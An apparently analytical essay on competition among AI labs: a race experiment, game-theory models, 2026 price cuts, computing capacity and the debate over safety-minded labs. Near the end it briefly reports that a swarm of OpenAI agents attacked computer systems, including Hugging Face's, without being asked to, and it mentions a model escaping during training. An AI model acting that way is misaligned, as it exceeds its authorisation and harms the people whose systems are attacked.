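In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played an online game as competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

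The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, or each player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players had a strong incentive to cut corners. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe could expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

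Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished the game. Both preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and players who took more risk in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

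The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, enough to raise a 50 percent probability to 70 percent. In fuller versions, which let the effect vary with the state of the race, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a round in which the player had chosen Safe. In the analysis planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, the corresponding figure was about 1.3 and not quite statistically significant. Players therefore seem to respond to recklessness in kind, as students did to selfish play in Potters and Suetens's experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

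The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis. This effect was barely significant in that version and not significant in another. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimate points the other way, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

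Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as causal. The risk in their game also fell only on the player who took it. The experiment offers some evidence about how people respond to a reckless competitor, but not about how they respond when that competitor also endangers them.

### Why the models disagree

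The models differ in what a lab can win, who bears the risk and what rivals can see. The table compares the assumptions behind each prediction.

| | What a lab can win | Who bears the risk | What a rival can see | How a rival responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gan** | One prize, on top of a business that every surviving lab keeps | All labs, and each lab's research adds to it | The other lab's commitment to a research share | It slows its research only if the prize is large enough |
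| **Fudenberg and Koh** | Profits that grow with its lead | Both firms, and only the leader's capability creates it | The other firm's capability, perhaps after a delay | It races until it catches up, then paces or races on |
| **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues** | The value of being first to AGI | All firms | A credible commitment to caution | It spends less on speed |
| **Ding** | A market that the rival can still contest | Both labs | A warning, but not the progress behind it | It may bring its research forward |

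The prize matters because a restrained lab changes what its rivals expect to win. In Gan's model, a lab that becomes more likely to win also becomes more cautious if the prize is large compared with what it would own anyway. Classic patent-race models lack this effect because a firm that fails loses only its research costs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down gives up its head start but keeps earning profits, so it loses little by trying restraint even if its rival does not slow down too.

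The models also differ on whether greater danger slows the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it does not, because the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy an AI, however bad the catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm can remove the danger by staying level with safety research, so higher risk makes it more willing to slow down. A lab's response to greater danger therefore depends largely on whether it believes that its own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or that somebody else would cause one anyway.

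The effect of adding labs also depends on assumptions about risk. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) finds that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria, and that additional players make the race less reckless. A year later, he and his coauthors found the opposite in a model where firms divide resources between speed and safety. In the main version of Gan's model, more labs also make each one race harder, but he assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

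The effect of openness depends on what it reveals and when. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that public information about capabilities generally makes a race safer than private information does, except when a small advantage is very likely to decide the winner. Competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, but those who learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win.

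In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Ding's, a rival that learns of a competitor's progress speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh, who favor openness, assume that firms know in advance their rival will see any attempt to get ahead, so they have less reason to try. Ding shows how openness can backfire when a lab has already made its progress before it decides whether to issue a warning. The rival's reaction can then no longer deter the lab from advancing and may only deter it from issuing the warning.

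## Which mode of competition best fits frontier AI?

AI labs compete in all three ways at once. As of late 2026, price competition best describes the sale of existing models, and quantity competition describes part of the build-out of data centers, where labs secure computing capacity years in advance. Labs also race to develop new capabilities, but so far the lead has changed often and the lab in second place has still earned money. A lab's social concern could therefore make its rivals compete less aggressively in one of these areas and more aggressively in another.

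### Prices for models already on sale

Labs charge software developers by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

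The price falls fastest just after a level of performance first appears, at 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first lab to reach a level may briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 25-fold a year for another.

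Lower costs reduce prices in either mode of competition, so falling prices don't show that labs compete in prices. In the running example with γ = 0.8, a cost reduction of 0.10 per unit lowers the price by 0.064 under quantity competition and by 0.083 under price competition. The order in which two rivals cut their prices in the summer of 2026 provides more specific evidence. The table follows the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Each pair of prices is for a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

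| Date in 2026 | Lab | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| **June 26** | OpenAI | It announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6. |
| **July 24** | Anthropic | It released Claude Opus 5 at $5 and $25, half the price of its flagship, Fable 5. |
| **July 30** | OpenAI | It cut Luna's price by 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20. |
| **August 10** | Anthropic | It made Claude Sonnet 5's temporary launch price of $2 and $10 permanent. |
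| **August 21** | OpenAI | It cut Sol's price to $4 and $20 for three months. |
| **September 1** | Anthropic | It released Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's price of $10 and $50, but charged 75 percent less for rereading stored text. |
| **September 22** | Both | OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. |
| **September 29** | OpenAI | It replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the charge for rereading stored text. |

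The charge for stored text matters because an AI agent that writes code rereads the whole conversation at every step. Woolf estimates that Anthropic's change on September 1 made Fable 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use, although its main prices stayed the same. Four weeks later, OpenAI set its own charge at 5 percent of the input price, the same rate Anthropic was using for Opus 5.5.

Woolf reads the sequence as tit for tat, and press reports about OpenAI's intentions support this. Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reports that OpenAI was considering a 75 percent price cut in mid-July to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. The Chinese technology blog 降噪NoNoise (2026), in *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* ("The large-model price war has reached Silicon Valley"), relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was preparing to cut prices because it expected Anthropic to do the same.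 Cutting prices in response to an expected cut by a rival is consistent with prices being strategic complements.

Two other explanations fit the same dates. The first is a common shock that lowered both labs' costs. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both labs said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Their September 22 releases also came within hours of each other, too close together for either lab to have set its price in response to the other's announcement. The second is pressure from other labs. Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart, on which Luna at its old price would have been worse value than a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

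Efficiency alone does not easily explain the timing, however. Costs were already falling quickly in 2025, but the leading labs hardly changed their list prices that year. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, and open models, which anyone with enough chips can download and sell. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks and open models in 10.5 percent. New closed models usually launched at their predecessors' prices. Something besides cost changed in mid-2026, and closer competition is a reasonable guess.

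The cuts were also uneven. Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's main prices, and OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra launched at the same $10 and $50, while the models just below them became much cheaper. This matches a model summarized in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, where a proprietary firm faces a cheap open competitor. In the model, customers who need little take the open product while those who need the best stay with the firm, so it does best to lower prices for those in between.

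### How easily customers switch

A rival responds to a price cut only if the cut could take its customers. In the running example, the slope of the reaction function is γ/2 under price competition and −γ/2 under quantity competition, so in both modes firms react less when their products are less alike.

Demirer and colleagues found that AI models were far from interchangeable in 2025. They used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 45 percent and had fallen back to 25 percent by December. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it drew customers almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than from rival labs' models. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model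 in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90 percent of their work.

Even the many companies that host the same open model did not compete as in textbook Bertrand competition, where the cheapest seller of an identical product wins nearly every customer. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cut its price by 1 percent gained only about 1.1 percent more usage. Some of that gain may not come from buyers' choices, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some customers.

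This estimate is probably too low to describe competition over longer periods. A host facing such insensitive customers would maximize its profit by charging about ten times its cost, which is hard to believe in a market where some models have more than 20 sellers. Demirer and colleagues measured responses to daily price changes, but a company may take months to move its software to another supplier.

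Newer figures suggest that customers did move. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs handled only 23 percent, although their total usage was still rising. The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, but that difference can't explain such a large drop.

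Data from OpenRouter overstate how readily customers switch models in the market as a whole. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which switch more slowly. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes from the weak relationship between price and usage that models are not yet a commodity.

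The evidence on consumers is thinner. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who pay for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 44 percent said they would keep their plan, 22 percent would downgrade, 20 percent would switch to a competitor, and 14 percent would stop using AI tools. Of the 24 who would leave, 14 (about six in ten) would go to a rival, compared with five in ten in the pizzeria example and eight in ten when γ is 0.8. This is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and the question was hypothetical.

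Price competition therefore describes this market, but it is less intense than in the running example. It is probably most intense for small and mid-range models and for developers who can switch by changing a line of code.

### When firms build capacity before they set prices

A lab whose chips are all busy gains no customers by charging less. Kreps and Scheinkman model competition with such capacity limits in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (1983). Two firms first build capacity, each without knowing how much the other is building. They then see each other's capacity and set prices. Although the firms compete on price, the outcome is the same as if they had competed on quantity.

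For example, suppose two firms sell identical products, buyers want 1 − p units at a price of p, and each unit of capacity costs 0.1 to build. Once the capacity is built, serving a customer costs nothing until it runs out. In the only equilibrium, each firm builds 0.3 units of capacity, charges 0.4 and makes a profit of 0.09. If the firms could instead wait for orders and then serve any number of customers at a cost of 0.1 each, they would undercut each other until the price was 0.1 and neither made a profit.

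Neither firm gains by changing its price once the capacity is in place:

- **Charging less.** The firm is already selling all it can, so it would sell the same 0.3 for less money.
- **Charging more.** At a price of 0.45, the firm would sell only 0.25, and its revenue would fall from 0.12 to 0.1125.

Firm 1 would also earn less if it built more capacity. If it built 0.4, the two firms would have too much capacity to settle on one price. Each would vary its price unpredictably between about 0.31 and 0.35, as shops do with sales, and firm 1 would earn 0.0825 instead of 0.09. By limiting their capacity, the firms therefore commit to avoiding a price war.

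The result also holds in the cases that matter most here. Yin and Ng (1997), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, find that it holds for products that differ, and Tasnádi and Bakó (2017), in *The Kreps-Scheinkman Game in Mixed Duopolies*, find that it holds when one of the two firms is public. So if rivals learn of a firm's consumer concern before they build, they should build less, as in the earlier quantity example.

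When a firm is already at capacity, cutting its price gives its rivals no reason to change theirs. If a consumer-minded firm in the example lowered its price from 0.4 to 0.35, its customers would pay less, but it would take no business from its rival, and the rival's best price would still be 0.4.

### Why the result rarely holds exactly

One fragile assumption in Kreps and Scheinkman's model is that the cheaper firm's limited supply goes to the buyers who value the product most. They acknowledge that this choice matters. If the supply went to buyers at random instead, half of all buyers in the example would be left for the more expensive firm, including some who would pay a lot. That firm could raise its price to 0.5 and increase its revenue from 0.12 to 0.125, so the outcome above would no longer be an equilibrium. Davidson and Deneckere found in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run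 Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (1986) that the quantity result is unlikely and that competition tends to be fiercer, according to a summary in a student thesis by Roerade.

Kreps and Scheinkman also assume that a firm can't sell more than its capacity. Boccard and Wauthy (2000), in *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, let firms exceed capacity at an extra cost per unit. If this cost is at least as high as the price under quantity competition, the result doesn't change. The further the cost falls below that price, the closer the result gets to ordinary price competition. With an extra cost of 0.25 in the example, the price would drop from 0.4 to 0.25 and, if the firms split the market evenly, each would earn 0.056.

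Kreps and Scheinkman did not offer the model as a description of any real industry. They expected real competition to have more than two stages, and thought that one could tell which mode applies to a market only from its details.

### Is computing capacity fixed in advance?

Labs commit to a lot of capacity and cannot easily get more at short notice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A lab that runs out of capacity would therefore probably have to pay a high premium for more, which is the condition under which Boccard and Wauthy get the quantity result.

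Labs also ration their products by limiting how much each subscriber can use, which a firm in pure price competition would never do. According to 降噪NoNoise, Anthropic was short of computing power when it extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 in July. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it said it would pass on the efficiency savings partly through higher usage limits and partly through lower prices. A company with idle chips would have no reason to limit paying customers' use, except perhaps to control its costs or stop abuse.

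But a chip does not have a fixed output. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5, so the same data center can serve more customers. Hardware is also improving in ways that simple measures don't capture. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity on the usual measure grew 2.6-fold.

An unexpected gain in efficiency can turn a quantity market into a price war. Suppose each firm in the example has built capacity of 0.3, and an advance then lets the same equipment serve twice as many customers. With capacity of 0.6 each, the firms could together serve more than the whole market. Prices would fall from 0.4 to somewhere between 0.07 and 0.2, and each firm's revenue would fall from 0.12 to 0.04. If the number of buyers also doubled, the price would stay at 0.4. Whether cheaper AI leads to a price war therefore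 depends on whether demand grows as fast as efficiency.

Demand also grew quickly in 2026. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to AI models, showing that the average cost per token fell to 43 percent of its April level while total spending rose, so usage must have more than doubled. Some of that growth came from better models rather than lower prices.

### Does one lab's build-out crowd out others?

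Under quantity competition, a lab should build less when its rival builds more, if demand stays the same. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which is compatible with the theory because both labs expect more customers. In the Kreps and Scheinkman example, twice as many buyers would lead each firm to build a capacity of 0.6 instead of 0.3, though each would still build less if only its rival expanded.

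Scarce chips create a different kind of crowding out. If Anthropic buys a chip, OpenAI can't have it, however much OpenAI wants to expand. An observer who sees OpenAI building less than it planned might then think it chose to scale back, when in fact it couldn't get enough chips. Large orders also increase supply over time. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second.

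Capacity is also an input to research. A lab might match a rival's new data center because it fears falling behind on the next model, even if the market for current models gives it a reason to hold back. Spending totals alone cannot separate these motives. Separating them would require a setback that affects only one lab, such as a data center delayed by a dispute over its power supply. If rivals then bought more capacity, that would support quantity competition, but if they slowed their buying because the race had become less urgent, that would support treating capacity as research effort.

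### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the top score has moved from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4 set it in March 2023, or about once every three or four months. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each stayed on top for around a year. After that, leads became short and the gains were mostly small.

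Followers are also close behind the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A lab cannot keep earning money for long without improving its models, since similar ones will soon be available almost for free.

Customers have not all gone to one winner either. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The biggest developer usually had 25 to 50 percent of usage and the second biggest 15 to 30 percent, so the second biggest developer's usage ranged from about a third of the leader's to nearly equal. These are shares of tokens, and profits may be less equal. In Doraszelski's patent race, a firm stops responding to its rival's extra effort with more of its own once the loser gets just over half of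 what the winner gets. AI may be near that point, in which case labs would react only weakly to each other's research.

The best argument for treating frontier AI as a winner-take-all race is that the decisive prize, an AI that outperforms human experts at everything, is still to come. We can infer little about that final race from a dozen small races for the top score. If labs expect such a prize, they may accept poor profits now to stay in contention, and their present behavior would depend mostly on what they think the final winner will get.

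### Could automated research make a lead permanent?

Faster AI progress does not by itself make a lead last longer. The usual reason to expect a final winner is that AI could take over AI research, so that the lab with the best model would also improve fastest. But if two labs follow the same path three months apart, and research becomes four times as fast for both, the follower will still reach each point three months after the leader. Those three months will contain what used to be a year of progress, which could be enough for the leader to win most customers.

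A lead can become permanent only if something speeds up the leader more than the follower. A lab could keep its best model to itself and use it only for research, so that competitors couldn't copy it or learn from it. Or it could spend its early profits on more chips than anyone else can buy. In the models by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a firm that can never become the favorite drops out even if it still has a fair chance of winning. The frequent changes of leader so far suggest that no lead in AI is permanent yet. Leads that last longer and longer would be an early sign that this is changing.

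### Which costs come early and which continue

Even if AI is a race, how a firm responds to a rival depends on whether it pays for its research in advance or keeps paying until somebody wins, and AI labs do both. In the models described earlier, when a nearly equal rival speeds up, a firm that pays in advance tends to do less research, and one that keeps paying tends to do more.

| Cost | When the lab commits to it | Likely response to a faster rival |
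|---|---|---|
| **Data centers and chips that the lab owns** | Before it knows who will win | It builds less, unless it is clearly ahead |
| **Computing contracts that it must pay for even if it doesn't use them** | When it signs | The same |
| **Researchers' pay and computing rented by the month** | For as long as it stays in the race | It spends more per month |

The balance between these costs is unclear. Anthropic's $10 billion a quarter looks like a running cost, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending the company could cancel. A data center is also less risky than a laboratory built for a single discovery, because an AI company that falls behind can still use its chips to serve customers.

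Research is clearly a continuing cost. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that individual models lose share within each application that uses them, as developers replace them with newer ones. A lab that stopped doing research would soon lose its sales. This pushes the industry toward the kind of race in which labs respond to a rival's effort by increasing their own, at least over the months in which they can hire people and reassign chips. Over several years, the large early payments matter more and may discourage a lab that expects to lose.

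### Labs that left and labs that spent more

Several start-ups stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024. Inflection AI's leaders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Amazon hired Adept's founders, and Character.AI stopped building its own large models after its founders returned to Google. Few new closed developers replaced them. Demirer and colleagues counted ten on OpenRouter in April 2025 and still ten in December, while the number of open developers grew to 75.

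Richer firms reacted to setbacks by spending more. After a cool reception for its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and recruited researchers for a new lab, reportedly offering very large pay packages. On a smaller scale, when GPT-6 Sol disappointed users in September 2026, OpenAI replaced it within a week with a better and cheaper model.

This looks like the discouragement effect for firms far behind and escalation for those close enough to catch up. But the firms that left also had the least money, and a start-up that can't raise its next billion has to stop even if its best response to its rivals would be to continue. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because the news doesn't cover a lab that quietly cuts its research budget.

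### Three decisions in sequence

The three modes fit together if a lab chooses capacity first, then capability, then price. It commits to data centers years ahead, spends months turning computing power into a new model, and can then change the model's price overnight. Each choice limits the next. A lab that didn't order enough chips can match a rival's research push only by diverting chips from serving customers. A lab also can't win a price war without the capacity to serve the customers it attracts.

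On this view, a lab considering a new data center anticipates the models it will train there and the prices it will be able to charge. Scarce capacity keeps prices up, as in Kreps and Scheinkman's model, until a jump in efficiency leaves labs with spare capacity. A new AI model earns a premium until others match it, as Roodman and Bye suspect from the way costs fall. The price cuts of 2026 fit both parts of this account, since they followed efficiency gains and came when several labs had similar models.

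Each view makes claims that evidence could contradict.

| View | Decision it describes best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Price competition** | The price of a model that rivals can match | Labs keep turning customers away at their posted prices, or a price cut takes no customers from rivals |
| **Quantity competition** | Data centers and long computing contracts | Labs can rent plenty of extra chips at a small premium, or they build more when a rival expands and demand has not changed |
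| **Winner-take-all race** | Research toward a decisive advance | Followers keep catching up within months and go on making good profits |
| **Layered view** | All three together | Labs adjust capacity about as quickly as prices, or the amount of spare capacity makes no difference to how they set prices |

The layered view fits the evidence best, but it is the hardest to refute, because an advocate can explain almost any reaction by assigning it to a suitable layer. The stages also overlap, since a lab sells one model while training the next and building data centers for the one after that, and income from the first helps pay for the others.

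The view predicts that the effect of a commitment depends on when rivals learn of it. If they learn of a lab's concern for consumers before they order their chips, they should order fewer. If they learn of it only after the data centers are running, and there is capacity to spare, they should cut their prices.

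## Does a safety-minded AI lab make its rivals retreat or escalate?

People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether a lab that shares their worries should help build it. Some argue that a safety-minded lab at the frontier sets an example that others copy and gains a say in the rules. Others argue that it is one more strong competitor whose presence speeds everyone up. Both are claims about how rivals respond. The public record contains a few such responses, most of them from 2026, when the leading labs began to discuss slowing down.

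### The argument for joining the race

Anthropic's chief executive makes the best-known case for a safety-minded lab. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's aim a "Race to the Top." Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its practices attract staff whom those companies also want. When a candidate joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, safety practices are strategic complements, because a lab that improves its own gives its rivals a reason to improve theirs.

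The order in which labs adopted formal safety policies fits this account. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. But the British government had also asked leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them would probably have written one anyway.

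Amodei says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In 2026 he began to call for binding regulation modeled on aviation. That September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the access of an employee. Less than three weeks later, the White House Accord asked all its signatories for outside auditors. A pressure group could have lobbied for the same things, but a lab can also try a rule on itself first, which makes it harder for other companies to call the rule unworkable.

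OpenAI made this argument before Anthropic did. In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Several people who worked there at the time left to found Anthropic, a second safety-minded lab, which now competes with OpenAI for the lead.

### The argument against

Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, but he concedes the main objection, that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

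Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to go public, and its last two quarters had been profitable. A slowdown that bound everyone might preserve its lead, so a leader that cared only about profit could propose the same thing. Karpf concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

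Safety-minded researchers face the same choice as a safety-minded lab. If many of them left the frontier labs, the loss of skilled people would slow those labs down, but the labs would also become less careful because the remaining staff would care less about harm on average. Whether the departures would reduce the danger depends on which effect is larger and on what the researchers did next.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives a simple calculation in favor of staying in the race. It assumes that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful lab builds it quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. If the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, its presence raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 percent, so stopping alone would be a mistake. But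 the calculation leaves out how the other labs respond. If the careful lab's presence makes everybody hurry, and the hurry lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 7 points whoever wins, a good outcome would be more likely without that lab in the race.

So the two sides could agree about how careful Anthropic is and still disagree about whether it should exist. To resolve that disagreement, they would need to settle how much its presence speeds up the other labs.

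### What the labs say they want

The theory predicts different responses to consumer, harm and winner concern, but labs rarely profess only one of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expresses all three in one sentence. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

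He is concerned about which state wins, and he says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. But a lab that speeds up to beat Chinese developers also lowers OpenAI's and Google's chances of winning, and they will respond to the extra speed whatever the reason for it.

OpenAI's Charter expressed harm concern when it warned that the last stage of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions." It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A lab that kept this promise would behave like the research charity in the vaccine race, which did not mind losing and so eased off when its rival sped up. But the promise covered only rivals that OpenAI approved of, so OpenAI could still race against the others.

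OpenAI has since moved away from that position. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the deletion to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

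OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also described a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to keep the company from chasing profit without limit. Such a cap makes winning worth less, so it should slow a lab down. But OpenAI gave it up when it restructured in 2025, and a rival that knew this would have little reason to rely on the current wording of OpenAI's mission.

The 2026 principles lean toward consumer concern. Altman wants AI to be cheap and widely available, and he cites this as his reason for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small." Under quantity competition, a rival that believed him should build less. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown faster than OpenAI's, but demand has also been rising, so Anthropic could still be building less than it otherwise would have.

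OpenAI also worries about concentrated power. Its *Introducing AI Futures* says that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy, and Euronews quotes Altman comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold. If OpenAI disliked its own dominance as much as anyone else's, this concern would lower the value of winning and of losing by the same amount, so it would barely change OpenAI's effort. It becomes winner concern if OpenAI trusts itself more than its rivals to share power.

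| | Anthropic | OpenAI | How rivals should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer concern** | People should get cures and growth soon | AI should be cheap and available to all | They cut prices and build less capacity, but hardly change their research |
| **Harm concern** | Safety work needs time to keep up | A late race would leave no time for precautions | They slow their research if there are few labs and each pays as it goes, but may speed up if there are many |
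| **Winner concern** | Authoritarian states must not be first | No company or small group should be in control | They speed up, unless they are far behind or pay in advance |

Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. This description covers both concern for consumers and concern about harm, but not who should win.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

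All three labs have accounted for their rivals' behavior in their safety policies. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the danger had changed. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

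Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that with a narrower promise to delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also began to list what it would do alone separately from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

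Such clauses make safeguards strategic complements. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and a terrorist will use whichever is less protected. The chance of an attack is 20 percent if either model lacks safeguards and 5 percent if both have them. A lab that adds safeguards therefore lowers the risk by 15 points if the other lab has them, and not at all if it doesn't. If each lab minds the customers it would lose by adding safeguards about as much as it minds 5 points of risk, it will add them if it expects the other lab to, and otherwise leave them out.

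A written clause can help with this, because a lab has more reason to keep its safeguards if it knows its rival will match any cut. The clause can also spread one lab's carelessness through the industry. OpenAI promises to stay more careful than the careless lab, but that requires little if the careless lab has almost no safeguards. Each lab also judges for itself whether its rivals' precautions are comparable, and it can save money by deciding that they are not.

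The reasoning is weaker for accidents inside a lab. If a model might escape during training, a rival's carelessness adds a second danger without reducing the first. So if a competitor relaxes its rules on what users may ask about biology, a lab could have good reason to do the same, but still have no reason to relax control over its own experiments.

### The exchange on slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a reply in which OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI at some point. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's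 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

Amodei published his first essay on September 12. He had become convinced that the labs must slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

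According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded favorably. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, but warned against concentrated power and insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

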